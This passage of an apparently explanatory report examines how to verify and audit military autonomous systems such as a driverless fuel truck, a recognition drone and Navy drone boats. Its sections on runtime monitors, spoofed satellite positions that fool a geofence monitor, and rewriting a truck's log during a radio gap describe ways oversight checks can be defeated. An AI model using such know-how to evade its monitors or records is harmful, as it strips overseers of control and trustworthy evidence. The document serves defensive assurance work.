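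An average failure rate can also hide failures that cluster in one condition. Suppose the truck fails on 1 run in 10,000 in clear air and 1 in 200 in dust, and a tenth of its runs are dusty. Its overall failure rate is about 1 in 1,700, which is better than the claimed 1 in 1,000. A clear month of 600 runs will usually pass without a failure, but a dusty month with as many runs will have about three. A trial of 2,995 runs would include about 300 in dust, and there is a 22% chance that all 300 would succeed.

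The unit could require 2,995 clean runs for each condition. Two roads and three kinds of weather make six combinations, which would take 17,970 runs, and testing in darkness or under jamming would add more. The unit could reduce the number of runs by concentrating trials on the conditions that engineers expect to be hardest and restricting the truck to conditions in which it has passed.

Deception is harder to include than dust, because the enemy can use it more often when it works. If enemy soldiers discover that a canvas sheet hides a parked vehicle from the drone, they'll use canvas every day. A failure that occurred once in 1,000 trial runs can then occur on most real ones. A team that is free to invent tricks can find some of these weaknesses in trials, but the number it finds is not an estimate of how often the truck will fail in war.

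### How a small stock error grows

In logistics, software can do every calculation correctly and still produce a badly wrong result. Suppose a unit uses 100 drums of fuel a week. At the end of each week, the software compares stock records to work out how much fuel the unit used, takes that figure as its forecast of weekly use, and orders enough to bring the stock up to three weeks' supply. Normally 200 drums are left, so it orders 100.

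In week 1, a driver in a hurry takes 10 of the 100 drums without scanning them. The record now shows 210 drums instead of 200, an error of 5%. At the end of week 2, somebody counts the drums and corrects the record.

| End of week | Real stock | Recorded stock | Use inferred by the software | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 210 | 90 | 60 |
| 2, after the count | 160 | 160 | 110 | 170 |
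| 3 | 230 | 230 | 100 | 70 |
| 4 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 100 |

The 5% error cuts the first order by 40% because the software overstates the unit's stock by 10 drums and also understates its need by 10 drums in each of the next three weeks. When the record is corrected, the software counts the 10 missing drums as extra use and orders too much. The depot that supplies the unit receives orders of 60, 170 and 70 drums, although the real need never changes. If the depot forecasts from those orders, it will pass an even larger swing to its own suppliers. Logistics researchers call this growth in the swings the bullwhip effect.

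Engineers can reduce the swing by averaging over more weeks. If the latest week counts for only a quarter of the forecast, the first order falls to 82.5 drums instead of 60. But the software will respond more slowly when an offensive really doubles the unit's fuel use. Frequent counts also reduce the swing, without slowing the response, but they take up soldiers' time.

An evaluator who checked only the ordering program would find no fault in it, so a reliability claim for this system has to cover the records too. The natural definition of failure is that a unit runs short, or that an order differs from the real need by more than an agreed amount.

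The quality of stock records matters more as armed forces connect them to larger systems. In September 2026 the Pentagon was extending Maven to logistics and supply-chain data, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). Stanley said the war with Iran had highlighted a need for better visibility of munitions stocks. Connecting databases can reveal records that disagree, but it can also spread a wrong count to many more users.

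### Drone boats off California

Two accidents in US Navy trials in 2025 show how hard it can be to tell what failed. On 23 June, a support boat was towing an unmanned vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the boat and capsized it, throwing the boat's captain into the water. The Navy told DefenseScoop that the vessel had received an "inadvertent command", but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

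Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) quotes a fuller account from Manson's book. The vessel was a 16-foot Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC) with autonomy software from the defence company L3Harris. Investigators found that an operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that disabled the lock on its autonomous mode. In that mode, the boat had to stay 80 metres away from all other objects, which was impossible while it was tied to the boat in front. It swerved from side to side and capsized the towboat, then turned back towards it for reasons that remain unclear. The towboat's captain had no way to take control.

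An evaluator testing only the autonomy software might have recorded the first part of this incident as correct behaviour, because keeping a distance is a sensible rule at sea. For the captain, the whole system had failed, including the operator, the lock and the rule. The Navy's contractors then added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. Those changes address this cause of failure, but they don't show how many others remain.

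In July, during another test off California, one drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second boat hit the stalled boat's side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), which carries a Reuters investigation, says two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea, built the boats. An unnamed person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Pentagon later paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, but did not say what had caused the accidents.

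The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) described the collision as apparently the first high-profile accident of its kind. "High-profile" matters here because the public learned of the collision through videos Reuters obtained, and a boat that stalls without hitting anything rarely makes the news. None of these accounts gives the number of trips or hours in the trials either, so they can't be used to calculate an accident rate. Two accidents would be a rate of 1 in 100 over 200 trips but 1 in 10,000 over 20,000 trips.

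The Navy has moved quickly since then. In July 2026 US forces used three of Saronic's Corsair boats to strike a naval maintenance site at Bandar Abbas in Iran, the first American use of sea drones in combat, according to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026). The same month, a GARC took part in the sinking of a retired warship off Hawaii. These events show that the boats can do such tasks, but they provide little evidence of how often the boats would succeed. Even if all three Corsairs did everything their operators wanted, three successes would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than 63% of such missions fail.

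### What 271 million miles can prove

Driverless cars have the largest civilian safety record, and unlike the record of the boat trials, it includes mileage. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Their rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone was 95% lower than that of human drivers.

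Waymo did this analysis itself, but outsiders can check much of it. Federal rules require the company to report crashes, including minor ones, and it publishes its mileage and a list of the reports it used. It takes its crash figures for human drivers from police records in the same counties and adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also corrects for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police. Peer-reviewed journals have published papers on the method.

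Even with so many miles, the figure for serious crashes comes from very few events. Waymo says its cars had 55 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which implies about three crashes instead of 58. Because so small a count can vary a lot by chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. A new fleet would need far fewer miles to show only that it was better than the human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, but reaching 95% confidence would still take about 14.3 million miles without a serious crash.

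The average reduction also covers large differences between cities and types of crash. Injury crashes were 90% lower in San Francisco but 65% lower in Los Angeles. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% lower, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48% lower. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so some of these would have been difficult for its software to prevent.

The record applies to a particular kind of driving. The benchmark leaves out freeways, the cities have no appreciable snow, and Waymo could not adjust for the time of day. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars also travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The supply truck may meet a crater that formed after its road was last mapped, and it may have no satellite navigation. It also faces an enemy who gains from every failure, which the cars in Phoenix do not. The 95%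 figure therefore can't support a claim about military trucks, even if they use very similar software.

Waymo's methods transfer to military systems much better than its results do. A defence ministry could count every collision, however minor, and every unplanned stop, disclose the mileage at least to its auditors, and report separate rates for each type of terrain and weather. Waymo also uses its crash record as a check after deployment, and relies on separate evidence to decide whether a new version is ready for the road.

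The comparison with human drivers would be the hardest part to reproduce. Police forces have recorded civilian crashes for decades, but few armies could say how often a crewed fuel truck takes a blocked road in dust. A driverless truck might be worth using even if it failed somewhat more often than a crewed one, because an ambush would destroy the fuel without killing a driver. To judge this, the unit would have to start recording the failed runs of its crewed trucks on the same two roads.

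## What can be verified before and during a mission?

Some faults, such as the truck planner's error about the age of reports, can be found without a trial run. Once the supplier has fixed that error, an engineer with access to the code can show that the planner follows its twenty-minute rule for every possible report. Nobody can yet show that the drone is right every time it reports an empty road.

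Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish direct control, such as an operator's power to override a machine, from indirect control, which depends on how much people can trust the machine's performance. Verification contributes to indirect control, which is the only kind people have over a truck that is out of radio contact.

### Why learned software is hard to verify

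The drone's recognition software is a neural network, a program that turns the brightness values in an image into a label through many layers of simple arithmetic. Developers supply labelled pictures instead of writing rules for recognising a lorry, and training adjusts the network's parameters, often millions of numbers, until it labels most of the pictures correctly.

The engineer has no complete specification for recognising a lorry in an image. A rule such as "never enter a road marked closed on the map" covers every case, because anyone with the map and the route can check whether the truck broke it. Nobody can write a similar rule for which patterns of pixels show a lorry, and the labelled pictures give the right answer only for those pictures.

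The engineer can't test every input either. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 brightness values with 256 possible levels each, so the number of possible images has about 362,500 digits. Most would look like noise, but nobody can list the ones a drone's camera will capture.

An update can also make earlier test results unreliable. Retraining can change every parameter, so a network that gets better at recognising lorries in snow may get worse at recognising them in dust. Suppose the old version labels 940 of 1,000 test images correctly and the new version 950. The update may have corrected ten mistakes and added none, or corrected 60 and added 50. Testers have to compare the two versions image by image to find out, and a unit operating in dusty conditions needs to know whether any new mistakes occur in dust.

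### What a proof about a neural network covers

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input in a chosen set. For a network f, a set of inputs X and a property ψ, the claim is that ψ(f(x)) holds for all x in X. Verification programs usually search for a counterexample, and showing that none exists proves the property (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*).

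Researchers most often study local robustness. They take one picture that the network labels correctly and let every brightness value change by up to a small amount. The network is locally robust at that picture if its label stays the same for every combination of such changes.

To prove this, the program calculates upper and lower bounds on each number as it passes through the network. Rough bounds are quick to compute but can be too wide. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer calculates x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, which both lie between −2 and 2, and the next layer adds those results. Adding the two ranges puts the total between −4 and 4. But x₂ cancels out, so the total is 2x₁ and lies between −2 and 2. If safety requires a total below 3, only the tighter bounds prove that the total meets this limit.

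When the bounds don't determine the answer, the program splits the problem into cases. In a common type of network, each unit either passes its number on or outputs zero, so 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, a number with 91 digits. Good bounds rule out most combinations, but in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the size of the network. Memory is another limit. In one of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's tests, the parameters of a single wide layer took up about 4 gigabytes.

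*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters. The network classifies photographs, and the 18 problems about it ranged from changes to a single pixel to slight changes to every pixel. A network's size is therefore a poor measure of how much a proof about it covers.

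The winning program solved 94% of the 3,373 problems in the main set, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The teams had voted on which groups of problems to include, so the figure doesn't predict how the program would do on an armed force's own network.

Training a network to be provably robust can reduce its accuracy. One network trained this way labelled 83.5% of a set of small test pictures correctly. A verifier could prove that 66.0% of the pictures would keep their correct label if every brightness value changed by up to 2/255 of the full range, and it timed out on another 6.6%. A similar network trained for changes of up to 8/255 labelled only 57.2% correctly, and 35.5% could be proved to keep their correct label under changes of that size.

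These changes are tiny compared with what a drone encounters. In one group of problems in the competition, a camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another group uses an object detector, the kind of network that finds vehicles in video, but its designers shrank the network and gave it images of only 52 by 52 pixels.

A label can be robust and still be wrong. If a drone's software labels a farmer's water tanker as a rocket launcher, a robustness proof for that picture would show that the software makes the same mistake on every slightly different version of it.

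Proofs are more useful when a network has few inputs and each has a physical meaning. The competition includes 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs that describe the positions and movements of the aircraft, so engineers can state in those terms which advice would be wrong. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last. For these, a monotonicity property might require that the estimated life never rises when a wear reading gets worse. A maintenance unit could use a proof of that property directly, though the proof wouldn't show that the estimate is accurate.

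The verification programs have bugs too. Ladner and colleagues found that eight of the 13 programs gave incorrect answers or answers without the required counterexample. One unfinished program gave 955 of these answers, and the winning program gave one. The mathematics also usually assumes exact numbers, but computers round them, so a result very close to the limit can depend on the machine that runs the network.

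A proof applies only to the exact parameters that the program analysed, so it no longer holds once the supplier retrains the network. But repeating the proof takes computing time rather than months of road testing. The competition allowed each program at most six hours for a whole group of problems, so a supplier could rerun a set of that size overnight after every update.

### A simple monitor for a complex driver

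Engineers who can't prove that a learned driver is safe can still limit its actions. Run-time assurance does this by surrounding a complex controller with simpler parts that engineers can check. *GURU* (2026) traces this arrangement, known as the Simplex architecture, to a 2001 paper by Sha and notes its later use in flight control and spacecraft. The F-16's automatic recovery from an imminent crash applies the same idea, with the pilot in the role of the complex controller.

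On the truck it would work in four steps, repeated ten times a second.

1. The complex controller, in this case the learned driving software, proposes a speed and a direction.
2. A monitor reads the truck's position and speed and calculates the distance to the nearest forbidden area.
3. A switching rule lets the proposal through if the truck could still stop in time after one more cycle.
4. If it couldn't, a simple backup takes over and brakes.

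The designers also need a rule for handing control back, or the truck may lurch between driving and braking. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers must design the switching rule separately for each use. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the purpose is to limit the learned controller's authority without making the controller fully verifiable.

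The proof about the monitor and the backup still holds after the supplier retrains the driving software, as long as the new software can't bypass them. But a heavier load can invalidate the proof even if no code changes, because the truck takes longer to stop.

### Stopping before a boundary

Suppose the forbidden area is a village, and headquarters has drawn a geofence, a boundary on the digital map that the truck must not cross. The truck drives towards it at v = 20 m/s (72 km/h), its brakes slow it by a = 4 m/s², and the monitor checks every Δ = 0.1 seconds. The braking distance is

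v² / (2a) = 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 m

The truck may pass the switching point just after a check and travel another v × Δ = 2 m before the next one. The switching point therefore has to be more than 52 m before the boundary. The margin above 52 m covers any delay in the brakes and any acceleration since the last check.

| Conditions | Braking distance | Distance between checks | Allowance for position error | Minimum distance for switching |
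|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 50 m | 2 m | 0 m | 52 m |
| Wet road, with braking at only 2 m/s² | 100 m | 2 m | 0 m | 102 m |
| One check per second | 50 m | 20 m | 0 m | 70 m |
| Position uncertain by 15 m | 50 m | 2 m | 15 m | 67 m |
| Speed of 10 m/s | 12.5 m | 1 m | 0 m | 13.5 m |

A monitor set for a dry road would let a truck on a wet one slide about 50 m into the village. Engineers can avoid this by always assuming the worst braking, but then the backup will often stop trucks that were in no danger. Where the valley road runs 40 m from the boundary, even the dry-road rule would stop a truck travelling parallel to the boundary at 20 m/s. The truck would have to slow to about 17 m/s to avoid being stopped. A monitor that accounted for the truck's direction would interfere less, but engineers would have more to verify.

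Stopping may also be the wrong response, since the backup protects only against the danger its designers had in mind. A truck that halts 3 m short of a village is safe in traffic terms but may be an easy target, and an aircraft can't simply stop.

### What the monitor can't check

The geofence works because the monitor can measure distance and speed. To check whether a reported vehicle is military, however, the monitor would have to recognise vehicles, which is the task that made the drone's software too complex to verify. A second recognition program could check the first, but *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that redundant learned components remain vulnerable to the same faults. A different kind of sensor would help more. Radar might show a vehicle's size and whether it is moving, but not who owns it.

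A simple monitor could still block some bad reports. It could reject a label that has no timestamp or that identifies a 60 m object as a vehicle, and it could hold any report of a launcher within 200 m of a listed school or hospital until a person has reviewed it. But it would not block a report that mislabels a civilian tanker in an empty field as a launcher.

The monitor also depends on accurate measurements. Suppose the enemy broadcasts false satellite signals that make the truck appear 100 m further back than it is. When the truck is 50 m from the boundary, the monitor calculates 150 m and lets it drive on. Wheel sensors would reveal a sudden jump, since the truck covers only 2 m between checks. They might miss an error that grows by half a metre a second and reaches 100 m in a little over three minutes.

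*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a study of mobile-phone networks, examines when a monitor can still evaluate its switching rule after someone has corrupted its inputs. According to the paper, the strongest existing guarantee for imperfect monitors assumes random errors with known characteristics. Enemy interference doesn't fit that assumption, so a proof that a truck will stop in time may not hold when an enemy is deceiving the monitor.

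Some dangers can be detected only by considering the whole trip. Suppose the truck has fuel for 60 km and the software chooses the ridge road, which is 35 km each way. If the truck stays on the road and hits nothing, a monitor that checks only for collisions and boundary violations would not intervene before the truck runs out of fuel 10 km from home. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes checking, before the vehicle carries out a high-level command, whether it could still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget.

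### Rules about what must never happen

Most requirements state what a system must do, such as deliver fuel within two hours, but a negative requirement states what it must never do. In their US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Fasano and Silva (2026) argue that the Pentagon lacks a structured way to write, manage and test negative requirements. Their examples for undersea drones include bans on entering certain areas without authorisation, limits on manoeuvres near sensitive infrastructure, and rules that end the mission under conditions such as failing sensors.

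Under one proposal, programme offices would treat each rule governing a drone's actions as a formal requirement, traced to a specific hazard, law or policy and to the test that verifies it. A separate program, called a sidecar, would run next to the mission software and block any action that breaks a rule. Ideally, an independent authority would build or certify the sidecar, so that the people trying to improve the drone's performance couldn't relax its limits. The rules would stay fixed while the mission software changed, and engineers would recheck every update against them.

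The proposal is untested. Fasano and Silva based it on published literature and cases, limited it to undersea vehicles and did not build a sidecar. Their poster of the same title lists two tasks for future research, running trials on active programmes and measuring how well negative requirements work.

Using a sidecar to enforce negative requirements is most convincing for rules that a simple program can evaluate, such as "never cross this boundary". Fasano and Silva also want the sidecar to enforce rules of engagement and ethical limits. But to enforce a rule against attacking civilian vehicles, the sidecar must recognise a civilian vehicle, and writing the rule as a negative requirement doesn't make that easier. Writing it that way still helps testers know what to look for, and it may persuade a programme manager to leave that decision to a person.

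The phrase "under any conditions" is also risky. The drone boat that capsized its towboat off California was following a sensible rule to keep 80 metres away from other objects, but the rule became dangerous when the boat was being towed.

Rules can conflict as well. Suppose the truck must never enter a closed road, never stop within 500 m of a village, and never turn back without permission. Headquarters closes the road ahead while the truck is passing a village, and then the radio fails. The truck now can't continue, stop or turn back without breaking a rule. Engineers can find such conflicts before departure if the rules depend on only a few conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 situations, and a program can check that each leaves at least one permitted action.

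### An assurance case for the truck

An assurance case combines these kinds of evidence into one argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It sets out what the evidence supports and under which assumptions. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023) describes similar steps for civilian AI. Assessors establish what needs protection, analyse the risks, set criteria, examine the measures taken and then judge the result as a whole.

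The main claim about the truck might be that it can make fuel runs on the supply road in dry weather, with radio gaps of up to 20 minutes, without a person approving each turn. Five narrower claims could support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The truck never crosses the geofence | A proof of the switching rule and brake tests with a full load | The position is accurate, and nobody is faking the satellite signal |
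| The planner ignores reports more than 20 minutes old | A check of the code covering every possible age | The drone's clock is right |
| The drone finds parked vehicles often enough | Field trials, with separate results for dust | The enemy hides vehicles no better than the testers did |
| Without radio contact, the truck always has a permitted action | A check of every combination of conditions, and trials with the radio off | The list of conditions is complete |
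| The software on the truck is the version that passed | A comparison of digital fingerprints before departure | Nobody has tampered with the program that compares them |

Very strong evidence can support the claims about the planner and the permitted actions, because they concern exact rules and a limited number of cases. The claim about the drone is weaker because it depends on field trials and a guess about the enemy, and an assurance case should make that difference clear. If an assessor is 95% sure of each claim and her doubts are independent, she should be only about 77% sure that all five hold (0.95⁵).

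The table also shows which evidence must be renewed after a change. If the supplier retrains the drone's network, the unit needs new evidence that the drone can find vehicles, but the brake tests remain valid. If the unit adds a heavy trailer, it must repeat the brake tests. Without such a table, a unit must either repeat every test or guess which ones it can skip.

The supplier usually writes the assurance case and has a reason to look for evidence that supports it. A reviewer can counter this by trying to break each assumption, for instance by setting the drone's clock ten minutes fast and watching what the truck does.

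### Who does the checking?

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, issued DoDM 5000.101, a manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, in December 2024. It covers live-fire testing and operational testing, in which ordinary users try a system under realistic conditions. A Pentagon guidebook from February 2025 covers developmental testing, done while engineers are still building the system.

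The military services run most operational tests themselves. The office approves test plans for the programmes it oversees and reports its findings to Congress and the Pentagon's leaders. By law it focuses on major programmes and others it selects, so it might never review a small purchase of driverless trucks.

In a memorandum of 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive, about half its previous size. He also ended its contractor support. He cited an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that did not support agility or efficient use of resources. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

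Removing duplicate work could speed up testing without weakening it. But someone has to understand a test plan to notice that it leaves out dust, and an office with half the staff must either examine fewer plans closely or spend less time on each. It also has to handle AI systems that may need new tests after every update.

In December 2025, GAO criticised the Pentagon's test policies for leaving out four practices that leading technology companies use to deliver complex products quickly (Jamison, 2025, *GAO Calls on DOW to Modernize Weapon System Testing Policies*). The four practices are involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds, using digital twins and threads, and collecting users' feedback throughout. A digital twin is a computer model that engineers update to match the real system, and a digital thread links the data from the system's design, tests and use.

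The military departments' policies largely repeated the department-wide ones, and programmes' plans did not reflect the four practices either. GAO made 13 recommendations to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force. These included having developmental and operational testers help shape a programme's acquisition strategy from the start, and making formal agreements with users on how to gather their feedback.

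The GAO report concerned weapon systems, but its advice also applies to the supply-road example. A tester who joined before the contract was signed could have asked how the planner measures a report's age. However, early involvement takes testers' time, and GAO recommended more of it about six months after Hegseth ordered the cuts at the operational test office.

### Checking a system whose workings are secret

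A supplier may refuse to reveal its software because competitors could copy it, and an armed force may classify its images because they show what its sensors can detect. An outside verifier can still check some claims, depending on what she is allowed to access.

| Access | What the verifier can check | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to run the system on her own images | Error rates in each operating condition | Parameters, code and training data |
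| The network's parameters | Proofs of robustness, and a thorough search for images that fool the network | Training data |
| The planner's source code | Exact rules, such as the limit on a report's age | The recognition network and its data |
| The training data, in a secure room | Which terrain and weather are missing, and whether test images were among the training images | Everything, from people outside the room |

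In every case she also needs the specification, the intended operating conditions and a definition of failure. She needs test images that the developer has never seen, and she must keep them from the developer afterwards, or the next version may be tuned to them. If she tests a copy on a laboratory computer, someone has to show that it behaves like the one on the drone when the camera is the same and the video is processed the same way.

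The verification competition shows that outsiders can, to some extent, assess a program whose code is secret. PyRAT, which came third, is closed-source, but the organisers ran it on rented computers under the same rules as the others and found no incorrect answers. They could easily check its counterexamples by feeding each one into the network and looking at the output. Checking an answer that no counterexample exists is much harder. As a long-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want programs to supply a proof with such answers, which a separate program could check.

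Similarly, if a military verifier finds a picture of a water tanker that the drone's software labels as a launcher, the supplier can confirm the mistake in seconds without revealing any of the software's parameters. But if the supplier claims to have proved that no small change to a picture can cause such a mistake, she needs either the parameters or a proof she can check.

A verifier needs independence as well as security clearance. Access to every file won't make her findings credible if the programme manager pays her, chooses her test images and can suppress her report. She should be able to report to someone who isn't responsible for meeting the delivery date.

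The fuel unit may not be cleared to read that report, but it can receive a short statement of the conditions in which the system passed, those in which it failed and those nobody tested. The statement should include the tested version's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the software's files. If the software on the truck has a different fingerprint on the morning of a run, the unit knows that the statement describes a different version.

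## What must be recorded to reconstruct an action afterwards?

A digital fingerprint identifies the software on a truck before it leaves the depot. If the truck then takes a wrong road, an investigator will also want to know what data the software received, what it did in response and whether anyone could have intervened. She can find out only if the machines recorded this at the time, so someone has to decide beforehand what to record.

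### Working back from the investigator's questions

| Question | Entries that answer it |
|---|---|
| Which software was running? | The fingerprint of each program and network, its settings, and who last changed them |
| What did the sensors pick up? | Images and readings, with any sensor faults |
| What did the software find in them? | Every detection with its score, including those it did not report |
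| What was the machine allowed to do? | The map version, closed roads, geofence, age limit for reports, and orders |
| What did it do? | Commands to the steering and brakes, and the truck's measured movement |
| Who could reach it? | The status of each radio link, and every message sent or received |
| In what order did things happen? | Synchronised times and numbered entries |
| What could the supervisor have done? | What the screen showed and when, her commands, and the time left before the fork |

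The log needs separate entries for commands and movements. If the planner ordered a truck to brake and it kept rolling, a mechanic should look at the brakes, but if the planner never gave the order, the fault is in the software or its inputs.

Annett and Giordano included operators' inputs in the archive they proposed. Inputs alone can mislead, because a supervisor sends no command whether she agreed with the truck's choice or never saw it. If a warning appeared 20 seconds before the fork while she was helping four other trucks, the record should show that too.

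The machines' clocks have to agree, or a message may seem to arrive before anyone sent it. Suppose the truck sends a message at t₁ by its own clock. The drone receives it at t₂ and replies at t₃ by the drone's clock, and the reply arrives at t₄ by the truck's clock. If messages take equally long in both directions, the drone's clock is ahead by

((t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)) / 2

With readings of 0.0, 5.1, 5.2 and 0.3 seconds, the drone's clock is 5 seconds ahead of the truck's. If the truck records this offset at every contact, an investigator can correct the drone's times.

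### A wrong turn at 06:14

One dusty morning, the truck turns into the valley road and finds a parked lorry blocking the way. Once the differences between the clocks are corrected, the combined log might look like this.

| Time | Machine | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 22:40:05, the evening before | Drone | User 17 raises the reporting threshold from 30% to 50% |
| 06:09:12 | Drone | Detection 4471: vehicle on valley road, kilometre 3, score 41%, below threshold |
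| 06:10:12 | Drone | Report 88: no vehicles on valley road; network version 4.2 |
| 06:10:40 | Depot | No radio contact with drone or truck |
| 06:11:12 | Truck | Report 88 arrives; truck sets off |
| 06:14:12 | Truck | Planner version 2.7, map 31; sighting behind report 88 is 5 minutes old, limit 20 minutes; turn into valley road |
| 06:17:02 | Truck | Obstacle ahead; truck stops |
| 06:20:30 | Depot | Contact returns; report 88 appears on supervisor's screen |

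The investigator starts from the moment the truck stopped and works backwards. Map 31 shows both roads open, so the truck did not take a road marked closed. The planner used a report well within its age limit. If the investigator had only the truck's log, she would probably conclude that the drone's software had failed to detect the lorry.

The drone's log shows that the software detected the lorry with a score of 41%, which would have been enough for a report the day before. User 17 works in the office that plans strikes, which needs a higher threshold, and raised the threshold without telling the supply unit. The supervisor could not have helped, because the report reached her screen six minutes after the turn.

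The remedy is to give the two offices separate thresholds. An investigator who blamed the network might have asked the supplier to retrain it, and the next lorry that scored 41% would still have gone unreported.

### Where each piece of data came from

She could follow this trail only because report 88 listed the detections it was based on. Data provenance is information about where a piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. In practice, each report includes identifiers for its inputs, for the version of the program that processed them, and for any person who edited the result.

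Provenance records also help limit the damage. Once the investigator knows that the threshold changed at 22:40, she can find every report the drone has made since then and every truck, map and planning program that received one. Without these records, the unit would have to warn everybody or guess whom to warn.

Provenance records could have helped with the school in Minab, where an analyst's note stayed in a system unconnected to the targeting database. But both systems would have needed the same identifier for the site, and somebody would have had to connect them. Provenance also can't show that a source was right, because a fully documented report can still rest on a bad image.

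### Running the event again

In a replay, engineers feed the recorded inputs through the same version of the software and compare the result with what happened. If the replay produces report 88 again, the investigator has good evidence that she has the right version, settings and images.

A counterfactual replay changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. When engineers set the threshold back to 30%, the drone's software reports the lorry, and when they give that report to the planner, it chooses the ridge road. So the truck would not have taken the valley road if user 17 had not changed the threshold.

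The threshold may not be the only cause. Suppose the engineers also try a picture of the same lorry in clear air, and it scores 85%. The truck would then have avoided the valley road on a clear morning under either threshold. Replay can show that the mistake required both the dust and the new threshold, but it can't determine which of them the unit should have prevented.

The engineers also can't use replay to find out whether the truck would have arrived by the other road. Replay can show which way it would have turned, but the log contains no images from the ridge that morning. Nor can they recreate the supervisor's decision, because the supervisor now knows about the lorry.

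Even an unaltered replay can fail to reproduce the event. Compression may have removed fine detail from the saved video that was present in what the network received, and a small difference can push a score across the threshold. A program that tracks vehicles from one frame to the next may also give different results if the replay starts at 06:09 instead of at take-off, unless the drone saved the program's internal state during the flight.

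If two reports reached the truck a hundredth of a second apart, a faster computer in the laboratory may process them in the opposite order. Some programs use random numbers, which engineers can repeat only if the log contains the starting value. The result of addition can also depend on the order of the numbers, because computers round after each step. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6, so a chip that adds the same numbers in a different order can produce a slightly different score.

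The investigator should run the unaltered replay several times before she changes anything. If only seven runs in ten produce report 88, a single altered run proves very little, and she has to compare how often each outcome occurs with and without the change.

### What a hash chain can and can't prove

People whom a log might embarrass have a reason to alter it. Alterations can be made visible with a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short code, often 32 bytes long. Changing even one character of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code.

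A hash chain links the entries of a log. If eᵢ is entry number i, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, then

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Each code depends on its entry and on the previous code. If somebody changes "41%" to "4%" in detection 4471, the code for that entry and all later codes no longer match.

Somebody who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate all the later codes, so a copy of the latest code has to be kept where that person can't reach it. The truck could send it to the depot with every radio message. But on the morning of the wrong turn, the depot was out of contact from 06:10:40 to 06:20:30. A person with control of the truck's recorder could have rewritten everything recorded in that time, including the turn, and calculated a new chain before the radio came back. The truck could reduce this risk by sending its latest code to the drone,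 which was still in range.

An intact chain shows that nobody has changed an entry since it was recorded, but not that the entry was correct. Report 88 was already wrong when the drone recorded it. The chain also can't reveal anything that was never logged. If the drone's software had discarded every detection below the threshold without logging it, the chain would still be intact but would contain no record of the lorry.

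Designers can make some omissions visible. If the recorder writes an entry every second even when nothing happens, a gap shows that it was off. UN Regulation 160, which covers crash recorders for cars, similarly requires the recorder to note that a sensor has failed, so that investigators don't mistake missing data for a period when nothing happened.

### Storage for an eight-hour flight

Storing the drone's video takes far more space than storing what its software found in it. The figure for uncompressed video is based on high-definition colour footage at 30 frames a second.

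| What the drone keeps | Rate | Total for eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed video | About 1.5 Gbit/s | 5.4 TB |
| Compressed video | 10 Mbit/s | 36 GB |
| Detection records | 10 a second, 1 kB each | 288 MB |

The compressed video takes up 125 times as much space as the detection records. One flight's 36 GB of video fits on a memory card, but a force that flies 100 drones once a day for a year would record about 1.3 million GB of video and about 10,500 GB of detection records.

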